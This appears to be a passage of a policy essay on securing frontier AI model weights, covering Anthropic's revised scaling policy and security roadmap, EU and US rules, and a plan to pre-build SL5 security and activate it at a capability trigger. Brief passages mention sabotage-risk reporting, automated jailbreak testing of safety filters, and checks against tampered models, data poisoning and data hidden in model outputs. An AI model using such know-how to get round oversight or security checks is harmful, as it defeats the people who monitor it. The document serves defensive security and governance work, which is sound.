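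The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3 removed both the threshold and this requirement.

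Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. The thresholds that called for protection against states were further away, but Karnofsky thought the last chance to change the policy might come relatively soon. He preferred to act before then, because abandoning a promise just as it began to apply would teach other developers that they could drop theirs whenever it was inconvenient to keep them. Anthropic therefore seems to have dropped the promise because it expected the promise to constrain it, but it did so before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it.

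Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They compare three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because Anthropic would have lost its position by pausing and would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding if it had relied on the escape clause. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. They still worry that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their promises without adding roadmaps or Risk Reports.

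The critic Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of Anthropic's decisions that troubled him. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying Mythos. That is some evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice money for safety without a binding rule. But outsiders can't tell from past restraint what the company will do when the next delay costs more.

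### What happened to the security goals?

The main entries for security in the roadmap's log, with the dates still ahead, are:

| Date | What Anthropic reported or plans |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | It has chosen and begun two "moonshot" research projects, completing its goal of launching them |
| 5 May 2026 | It postpones the projects' first phase from 15 May to 30 September |
| 19 October 2026 | It has "broadly achieved" the aims of both projects, and adds data-centre and platform security to its general hardening |
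| 1 January 2027 | Target for comprehensive records of critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats |
| 1 July 2027 | Target for a "strong majority" of a list of general security improvements |

Anthropic met the first goal without much difficulty because it only had to start the research. The two projects were harder. One was to build a mock research environment with extreme security, and the other was to find a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of model weights.

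Anthropic postponed the first phase ten days before it was due. It said it wanted to use the same resources to speed up general hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. This was probably sensible, because a prototype protects nothing by itself, and attackers can already exploit ordinary weaknesses. But the change shows that the first date did little to constrain Anthropic, which could extend a deadline of a few weeks to several months by adding a log entry.

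In the same entry, Anthropic wrote that after its first discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This doubt mattered because RAND and the draft SL5 standard both rely on isolation to protect weights from the most capable states. In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) had written that its long-term reason for the research was that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target the company.

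### Anthropic's trial of isolated working

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure as they would look under extreme security. It ran computing jobs in test environments to find out how much productivity it would lose. It also looked at which systems would take longest to adapt for work on an isolated network. It listed the controls it would need and began putting some of them into regular use.

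These results are useful in the dispute about early hardening, which is partly about how much security slows research. But Anthropic did not quantify the slowdown in its October update, so other developers can't use the results to plan their own isolated networks.

The trial largely left out physical controls to match the isolated environments, one of the slowest parts of the upgrade, because Anthropic gave priority to other work. A prototype without these controls can show whether researchers can work without an internet connection, but not how long the company would need to build secure rooms or how researchers would cope with leaving their phones outside and needing an escort.

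Anthropic nevertheless became more willing to use isolation. In October it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It also planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. "Highly restricted" may not mean fully isolated, so the doubts from May could still apply to the company as a whole.

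The second project produced a prototype that checks whether answers from models in regular use come from the right weights. Anthropic now also signs all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless error. Checks like these could expose someone who had secretly altered or replaced a model. They may also make it harder to hide stolen data in a model's answers, but they don't stop a thief who copies the weights by another route.

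### Will the hardening come too late?

The date for general hardening looks late compared with Anthropic's own forecast. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could, "as soon as early 2027", fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If that happened on 1 February 2027 and Anthropic finished the hardening exactly on time, the hardening would come five months after the capability. A model that can do this work is an obvious target for a rival state, so it could be exposed during those five months even if general hardening were enough to protect it afterwards.

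Meeting the roadmap's goals probably wouldn't be enough. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models at this threshold, but the roadmap sets no date for reaching it. The company describes the hardening as many small improvements. These may well stop many criminal groups and make attacks harder for states, but Anthropic has not claimed that they will add up to any of RAND's security levels.

Anthropic expects to have accomplished "most" of its goals by the time research is automated. Among these goals it names the moonshot projects, better testing of its safeguards against misuse, automated investigation of attacks, proposals for policymakers, monitoring of internal development and systematic alignment checks. It doesn't name general hardening. The list isn't complete, so Anthropic may still hope to finish the hardening by then, but the July target doesn't require it to.

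In May, the company said it was accelerating the hardening and expected significant progress within months, so much of the work could be done before the final date. In October, however, it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform without moving the deadline. These additions filled part of the gap left by the isolation trial, but the company had less than nine months for the new work. Secure buildings usually take years, so the additions are probably measures for existing sites or early steps in new ones.

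The forecast may already be out of date. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news summary, cites a November *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary also covers criticism of the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may concern automated research. If so, Anthropic reached the threshold at least seven months before the hardening is due, but this is a guess based on a weak source.

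### Did the dates make Anthropic work faster?

The best evidence that they did comes from outside weight security. Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original goal, which the company had only "moderate confidence" of achieving by 1 January 2027 but achieved on 6 October.

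Anthropic tested the method by comparing an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had announced beforehand what it would compare and published the result, which gives outsiders much more to judge than "broadly achieved" does.

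The record suggests that target dates influenced Anthropic's security work less than management's decisions did. Anthropic didn't attribute its company-wide security effort of spring 2026 to a target date. In May it postponed the moonshot research, which had a target date, to put more resources into hardening.

Another goal, on alignment, was due on 1 October. Anthropic reported on 19 October that it had done most of the work but had tested its arguments less than it intended. It then retired the goal in its existing form while it considered which goals would be most effective. A developer can learn from a goal and replace it with a better one, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company if it can withdraw the goal after the date has passed.

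Karnofsky expects milder penalties to work, because a missed goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He admits that nobody yet knows whether they will work as well as the threat of having to stop training. The roadmap probably helped small teams finish well-defined projects, since employees knew the company would have to report on them. There is little sign so far that it made Anthropic do anything large and expensive that its leaders wouldn't have chosen anyway.

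In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the security and safety standards it required before training its next generation of models. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress in January.

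Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. It also doesn't correspond to a date in the roadmap. In practice, Anthropic made training conditional on better security, much as its old policy would have done, but it chose the condition itself and could drop it. The six-week delay shows that a developer can slow down on its own for a while, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument, because he thought protection against states might take years.

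### What can outsiders check?

Because Anthropic keeps a log and an archive, outsiders can check the dates and wording of its goals, including that it moved the moonshot deadline and what reason it gave. They can't tell whether it moved the date because hardening was more urgent or because the research was going badly. This matters because Anthropic said it would try to avoid weakening goals for the second reason.

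The hardening goal is much more difficult to assess. Anthropic doesn't publish the full roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. If the list contained 50 improvements and Anthropic counted 40 as a strong majority, it could finish the 40 easiest, leave out the 10 that would protect most against state attackers, and correctly report that it had met the goal.

Employees can check Anthropic's claims better than outsiders can. All full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted roadmap. Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. This makes it risky for the company to claim it has met a goal that many engineers know it has missed, although an engineer outside the security team may not know whether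 a particular control works.

Risk Reports give the public some further information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the security of model weights. Since July, Anthropic has had to acknowledge each redaction in the public version. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it still has some incentive to deny that one has, though admitting it is now much less burdensome.

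The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review earlier and must approve the reviewers. METR has already examined a Risk Report and, according to thezvi, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Such reviews test Anthropic's reasoning about risk. Neither they nor the annual review of Anthropic's procedures have to determine whether the company has completed its security improvements.

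Anthropic could make the July 2027 goal easier to verify without helping thieves. It could publish the number of improvements on the list, say how many count as a strong majority, and let an independent auditor confirm confidentially which ones work. The auditor could also report whether the unfinished items include the most important ones.

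## Do laws and government programmes set thresholds or dates?

Anthropic chose its own security goals and target dates, and can change both. A public rule could take that choice away, but the main rules in the European Union and the United States mostly leave weight security to the developer. Most of these rules apply once a developer uses enough computing power in training, and some duties apply only if the developer also has enough revenue. Their dates determine when developers must publish documents or hire auditors. None of the rules in the table requires a particular level of security, such as RAND's SL3, by a particular date.

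| Rule | Who or what it covers | What it asks for on security | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, for models presumed risky above 10²⁵ calculations in training | A goal the developer chooses, plus listed controls or equivalents | Reports by the time of release, then regular updates |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | A published description of how the developer secures weights | Yearly update |
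| New York, RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | A safety framework | Enacted December 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | A published description, compliance with it and a yearly audit | Framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability | Voluntary cooperation with the government | Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set the threshold |
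| White House accord of September 2026 | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside assessments | None for the companies |

### Why lawmakers count computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The three American states set their threshold ten times higher. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that regulating by capability would be more direct, but that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

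Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use. There is therefore almost no delay in detecting that a run will cross a compute threshold, and the duty can begin before there are any weights to steal.

But computing power is a poor measure of danger. If the amount needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take an eighth of that in two years, far below the American threshold. The threshold will also cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

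The EU's compute threshold has the same problem. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security rules had assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or explore others, including ones based on capability. Regulators can reasonably use computing power to decide which developers must test and plan, but they can't use it to tell which models need SL4.

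### What does the EU Code require?

Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, though following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code's safety and security chapter might shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

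Under the Code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protection should stop. The developer must consider outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors", along with its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer that expects foreign intelligence services to attack should therefore include them. Each developer is also asked to explain how far its measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report, but the Code does not assign a RAND level to any capability.

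A stated minimum would have been possible. An example framework from METR calls for at least RAND's SL3, with higher requirements for riskier models.

The Code is more specific about individual controls. A developer must keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, and check at least every six months who has access. It must also vet people who could reach the weights and regularly have testers try to break in. The developer can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. Most of the list resembles good commercial practice. The list includes confidential computing "as appropriate", but not the isolated networks or hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends against state attackers.

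Developers may phase in the required controls "in line with the increase in model capabilities", which in effect makes this a capability-triggered upgrade. That makes sense for a half-trained model that can't yet do much, but it doesn't help with a building that takes three years to construct.

Other parts of the Code partly make up for this. The developer must divide each main risk into tiers of capability and describe in general terms the security each tier would require. At least one tier must be beyond what its model has reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing ones. Suppose a developer forecasts that it will reach the next tier in 12 months, but its security plan for that tier includes a secure building that will take 36 months to complete. The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the Commission, could see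 that the building will be two years late.

The Code doesn't require developers to state how long each major security control takes to build. The periodic review of a developer's framework covers only the next 12 months, and the description of planned technical work covers only the next six. Adding lead times would be a small change and would show the AI Office which work has to start now.

The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Developers therefore don't have to spend money protecting weights that few people would bother to steal.

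### Do the state laws require a level of security?

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses them. Legislators' stated aim, in the law's findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), was to create more transparency.

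New York's bill was originally more demanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), written before the governor signed the bill, describes it as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Even that wording did not specify which attackers a "reasonable" protection should stop. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the enacted laws lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections in New York, much as in California.

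The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor's signature, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see the unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Such audits could fill a gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade, for which no auditor had to confirm that the company met its standard.

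The audit is only as demanding as the developer's own framework. An auditor can check whether Dunmore meets SL3 if its framework promises that, but has much less to check if the framework promises only "appropriate measures". The law may therefore encourage companies to promise less, although customers and critics might notice. A developer can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law would probably have allowed Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it.

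Under Illinois law, developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither date is a deadline for reaching a particular level of protection, unlike the US deadlines for post-quantum encryption, by which the new protection must be in place.

The bill's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, and includes the theft of weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the developer might not have to report the theft. Regulators would then miss some of the best evidence that existing security was too weak.

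Federal action could still displace the state laws. In December 2025, the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard intended to override them. The law firm Crowell & Moring questions whether this could succeed without authority from Congress.

### What have the June order and the White House accord added?

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* comes closest to a government-set capability threshold. It told federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the agencies' deadline is 1 August 2026 and the director of the National Security Agency has a leading role.

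When a government sets the threshold, the developer is less tempted to read an unclear result as a negative one. But this threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could automate AI research might fall below it. It also can't force anyone to improve security. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the system is voluntary, and quotes a clause under which the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or advance clearance.

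On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside assessor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

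The accord mainly concerns how models behave. According to the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to monitor dangerous abilities and make sure their models don't hack other systems. These passages don't mention stolen weights. An assessor might examine weight security as part of a company's controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

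The accord gives the companies no deadline. A separate order signed the same day gave the government 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. That could eventually produce a shared security level, but the companies would be writing a standard they would have to pay to meet.

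### What would make a public rule work?

A public rule can keep a developer from falling behind because it alone adopted strong security. Suppose that upgrading security would slow research by 10% at each of two equally fast companies. If only one upgrades, it progresses at 90% of the other's pace, but if a rule makes both upgrade, they stay level. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law suggests that a leading developer can accept a shared rule, though audits burden a developer much less than SL4 would.

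The rule would need to set a security level that an inspector can measure. "SL4" isn't precise enough, because experts disagree about which measures it should include. A regulator could instead require hardware that limits outgoing data to a certain rate, then send an inspector to test it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce such standards. Agencies can usually revise a technical standard more easily than legislators can revise a law.

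Existing standards are less ambitious. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), for example, is voluntary, and the global standard it should feed into covers only baseline security. Inspectors also lack agreed methods. Specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important tasks in AI security.

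Regulators also need people to carry out inspections. The experts who drafted the EU's security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with much higher pay for technical specialists. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. Without such people, the office will struggle to judge whether a developer's forecast of its next capability tier is plausible.

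Finally, breaking the rule must cost more than complying with it. If a company saves an amount C by skipping an upgrade, and inspectors have a probability q of catching it, a fine F deters a company that cares only about money if

q × F > C.

If a security upgrade costs $100 million and a company that skips it has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the company from skipping it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity may add to the cost of a violation. These fines may be enough to make companies publish a framework, but they would be far too low to enforce security that can withstand attacks by states.

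### A proposal to tighten the rules in phases

Belfield proposes a stronger penalty, under which a company that refuses oversight could not accumulate the advanced chips it needs to train a frontier model. Governments could enforce this in practice because losing access to chips would threaten the company's whole business, and few companies make the chips.

Belfield would at first require companies only to notify the government of large training runs and tell it how they protect the weights. As models become more capable, the government would turn these disclosures into stricter, codified security requirements, such as ones based on RAND's scale. Notification could likewise become a risk assessment before each run and eventually a requirement for official approval. Auditors could receive usage reports from large data centres, and regulators could inspect the chips.

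This gives companies and inspectors time to learn, and avoids requiring SL5 before anyone knows how to build it. But Belfield ties the stricter phases to growing capability and risk rather than to dates, so companies may again have too little warning. If a regulator announces SL4 only when models already need it, every company will be late with the controls that take years to put in place. The regulator would therefore have to publish the later requirements well before they apply.

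The plan also assumes that progress will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let companies build frontier models without large, visible concentrations of chips. Even if the assumption holds, he thinks the institutions he describes, including an international agency, may take years or decades to build.

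## Can preparation follow a calendar while activation waits for a trigger?

Belfield's phased rules would require stronger security only as models become more dangerous, which may be too late for anything that takes years to build. A developer can reduce this problem by building the slow parts by a fixed date, whatever its models can do by then. It can wait to switch on the controls that hamper researchers until a model gets close to the dangerous level.

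The SL5 Task Force is working towards separating preparation from activation in this way. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, while the task force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months. In his essay for IFP, Nevo argues that having the tools ready doesn't by itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to deploy them until a model becomes important enough to national security.

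The draft SL5 standard already combines a date with a trigger. It sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for having the means ready. Its strictest controls protect "covered models", those past a capability threshold that the developer has chosen for SL5.

### Why does a six-month activation need so much less warning?

In the earlier example, a developer needed 2 months to detect a capability and 24 months to upgrade, while capability doubled every 4 months. It had to set its threshold about 90 times below the dangerous level. If it has already done the slow work, only the activation remains after the decision, so L falls from 24 months to 6:

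k = 2^((2 + 6) / 4) = 2² = 4.

The gain is so large because capability multiplies while the months only add up. Every 4 months cut from the lead time save one doubling, which halves k. Cutting 18 months saves 4.5 doublings and so divides k by about 23. The faster capability grows, the more the developer gains:

| Capability doubles every | k if the upgrade takes 24 months | k if activation takes 6 months | k if activation takes 3 months |
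|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 90 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2 months | 8,200 | 16 | 5.7 |

If models become dangerous once they can do 167-hour hacking jobs, the developer could raise its threshold from just under 2 hours to about 42. It probably shouldn't raise it that far, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A 16-hour threshold would give the developer about 13.5 months of warning, and it needs only 8.

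Faster activation also makes a wrong forecast less harmful. Suppose the developer sets its threshold expecting a doubling every 7 months, but the doublings come every 4 months. The exposure gap is 11 months if the upgrade takes 24 months, but only about 3.5 months if activation takes 6.

The developer still has to forecast when to start the other 18 months of work. Suppose it decides in April to activate, but its secure building won't be ready until December. Full activation can't begin for eight months, which adds eight months to the exposure gap. The combined approach therefore works only if preparation starts early enough.

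### What to build now and what to leave switched off

Whether a control should wait for a trigger depends on how long it takes to prepare, how much it disrupts daily work and whether anyone knows how to build it. The table applies these criteria to the main requirements of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues don't sort the requirements this way.

| When | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Secure sites, with shielding designed in from the start | They take years, and researchers notice little until the entry rules apply |
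| Build now | An organisation that vets staff, and enough vetted people to run a site | A finished building is useless without them |
| Build now | Agreements with chip makers on security features | Designers must include the features before the chip goes to the factory, though the developer can order the chips later |
| Prototype now | Shielded racks and weight enclaves | The task force hasn't settled how much shielding and what data limits they need |
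| Prototype now | Training inside a single enclave | Current training methods may not fit |
| Switch on later | Disconnection from outside networks | Staff lose online tools and services |
| Switch on later | A ban on unsigned code and live programming next to the weights | Every experiment that needs the weights has to wait for testing |
| Switch on later | Escorts and the two-person rule | Every visit takes more people and more planning |

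The controls in the last three rows are the most likely to make researchers resist SL5. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation of information typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to a remote data centre. A developer therefore has good reason to delay these controls until it has a model that justifies them.

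Some other controls must start early because they guard against damage that a developer can't easily undo later. If someone tampers with a chip on its way from the factory, or poisons training data, the chip or data will still be compromised when the company activates SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to record which version of a detector screened each batch of data, so that they can scan it again when detection improves. Developers can easily keep these records if they start early, but probably can't reconstruct them afterwards.

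Undiscovered intruders pose a similar problem. A developer that moves its research tools into an isolated network may move an intruder's software in with them. Isolation would make it harder for that software to send out the model weights, but the software could still sabotage research. Supplier checks, data screening and the search for intruders therefore have to run from the beginning.

### How London prepares for a flood barrier it doesn't need yet

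The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, took years to build. It normally stands open so that ships can pass, and the Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts water high enough to spill over the walls upstream.

The agency expects that, because of rising seas, the Barrier will stop giving the required protection against storm tides in about 2070. The agency will then need a better barrier, or a new one further downstream. Nobody knows exactly how fast the water will rise, so the agency can move the dates in its long-term plan, Thames Estuary 2100.

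*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2020) explains that a trigger must leave enough lead time to adapt before the existing defences stop meeting their objectives. The same rule applies to a capability threshold. Because the timing of sea level rise is uncertain, planners should base the decision to adapt on what they observe and not only on a model's forecast. That way they can act later if the sea rises slowly and earlier if it rises fast.

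The Environment Agency tracks these changes with ten indicators, which it lists in its monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). They include sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Barrier, property, habitats and public attitudes to flooding. The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

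The main dates for the future of the Barrier come from two parts of the current plan, the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, which it last revised in December 2025, and the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*:

| By | What the agency and its partners plan to do |
|---|---|
| 2030 | Review the options, draw up a plan for securing land, and start the next full update |
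| 2040 | Choose an option |
| 2050 | Have the land for a new barrier ready |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working |

The agency has to choose between seven options 30 years before it needs the result, because detailed design and construction take many years. Four of the options are very close in costs and benefits. Until it chooses, the agency intends to secure the right to land for all seven, so that nobody builds houses on the site of a future barrier. An AI developer could likewise reserve a site and its power supply before it knows which model will need them.

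The first full review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan brought the date for choosing an option forward from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The review also raised the estimated time needed to plan the upgrades downstream of the Barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15. If experienced flood engineers can underestimate a lead time by a factor of two or three, the SL5 Task Force could easily do the same for an activation that nobody has carried out.

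During the 2021 review, the agency said it proposed to change only the dates for raising the defences, not the heights. AI developers could usefully apply the same rule, keeping the security standard and moving only the deadline. Anthropic instead changed its ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it.

London's problem is easier, partly because sea level rises slowly. At the mouth of the estuary, it rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise about 11 centimetres in the 30 years between the choice and the new barrier, though the rise is accelerating. If AI capability doubles every 4 months, it nearly triples during a 6-month activation.

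The agency checks every five years, which is frequent relative to its 30-year lead time. For a 6-month activation, the same ratio would mean testing models every month, and some of the most informative tests take longer than a month. Tide gauges also give much clearer readings than tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, and rising water doesn't require any company to stop selling a product.

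### How could a developer test the six-month claim?

By early 2021 the Thames Barrier was nearing its 200th closure, so its operators know how the gates behave when they are needed. A developer that prepares SL5 security but doesn't activate it has no such record. It could build one by rehearsing with a model that doesn't need that level of protection.

Timing of the rehearsal should start when managers give the order, preferably without warning the teams. Staff would move every copy of the model into the secure site, get the researchers' programs tested and signed, organise shifts of vetted people and cut the outside connections. Researchers would then try to do a normal month's work there. Timing should stop only when skilled attackers have tried to get the weights out and failed. If managers could stop it by declaring the controls active, the rehearsal would not show how long it takes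 to secure the weights.

Nevo's pilot facilities would be one place to rehearse. He proposes that agencies such as the NSA and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, break-ins, deception and real employees' login details. Commercial testers can't imitate all of these methods. He also wants companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly, which would show whether a prepared site can recover from a failed test within the six months.

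A small pilot can make activation look too easy. If reviewers can test and sign 25 programs a week, a pilot with 50 programs would take two weeks, but a whole company with 2,000 would take 80. To finish in 26 weeks, the company would need about three times as many reviewers, trained before activation was ordered. The developer should therefore measure each step's rate as well as the total time.

The pilots would run only finished models, so developers who rehearsed there would learn little about how to move a half-finished training run into an enclave.

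Several rehearsals are better than one, and the developer should plan around the slowest. If three attempts take 5, 6 and 10 months, planning for 10 months raises the required k from 4 to 8 at a 4-month doubling time. The developer could cover the increase by setting its threshold one doubling lower.

### What happens while the controls wait?

Prepared controls need maintenance to stay ready. Staff need new background checks, and replacements for those who leave need training. Researchers write new tools that the reviewers haven't seen. An enclave's data limit depends partly on the size of the model inside, so a limit chosen for one generation may be wrong for the next.

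London has the same difficulty with its tidal defences. Most are still in good condition, but the agency reports that climate change is making them deteriorate faster. A developer would have to pay for upkeep every year and repeat the rehearsal after any large change in how it trains models. Otherwise, an activation time that it measured as six months in 2028 could be twelve months by 2030.

The developer also pays long before it benefits, and may never benefit if progress slows. It can recover some of the cost by using what it has built. Nevo's pilot facilities would run sensitive work for government clients, and the Thames plan allows other uses of reserved land in the meantime. A company could let ordinary staff work in its secure building, but a visitor might hide a listening device there, so the company would have to search the building thoroughly before activation. Starting with work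 that already needs some secrecy, such as research on new training methods, would be safer.

### Would anyone choose to activate?

A developer that has prepared its security controls can still decide not to activate them, for fear of falling behind less careful rivals. Nevo leaves open whether companies should eventually activate the controls voluntarily, for a reward, or because a law requires it.

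The draft standard doesn't solve this either, since each developer decides which models are covered. A company that has spent a lot on preparation might also feel safer than it is. Its managers could keep postponing activation, reasoning that they can always do it later, even when only a few months of warning remain.

The Environment Agency has a date for the decision as well as the building work. It plans to choose by 2040 using the evidence it has then, even if that is still uncertain. A developer could copy this by promising to activate stronger security automatically when a model reaches the threshold, unless its board publishes a reason not to. The developer could also set a date by which the board must review whether to activate, even if no test result has raised concern.

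Such a promise should be easier to keep because activation, unlike a theft, is largely reversible. If later tests show that the model was harmless, researchers can return to their old working conditions after some months of slower work. This is a good argument for activating even when the evidence is ambiguous.

### When are six months still too long?

Dunmore, the hypothetical developer with 8 months of warning and a 3-month detection delay, would still be late. But a 6-month activation would cut its exposure gap from 7 months to 1 (3 + 6 − 8). It could close the remaining gap by taking the model offline for a month, which is much more bearable than doing so for seven.

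Real intervals between capability levels could be as short. OpenAI could not rule out High for one model, and six months later it could not rule out Critical for another. A developer that began a six-month activation at the lower level would have finished only when the higher level could no longer be ruled out.

A small k also gives less protection against sudden jumps, because a model six times as capable as the last one can exceed a margin of 4 but not one of 90. The developer should therefore hold some of the time it gains from fast activation in reserve and set its threshold well below what the formula allows.

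Preparation may come too late. According to the task force's own page, developers seem unlikely, on the default path, to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. In May 2025 Thiergart said the industry was not on track even to have the option of SL5. The Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* describes the task force's work as writing standards, building proofs of concept and advising developers. Companies or governments still have to pay for the sites and persuade chip makers to change their designs.

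### What has no frontier developer shown yet?

No frontier developer has publicly reported a full SL5 activation or a rehearsal of one, so the six months remain a target. The restricted clusters that Anthropic had set up by November 2026 come closest to a partial test. The company hasn't published how long the move took or how much it slowed research.

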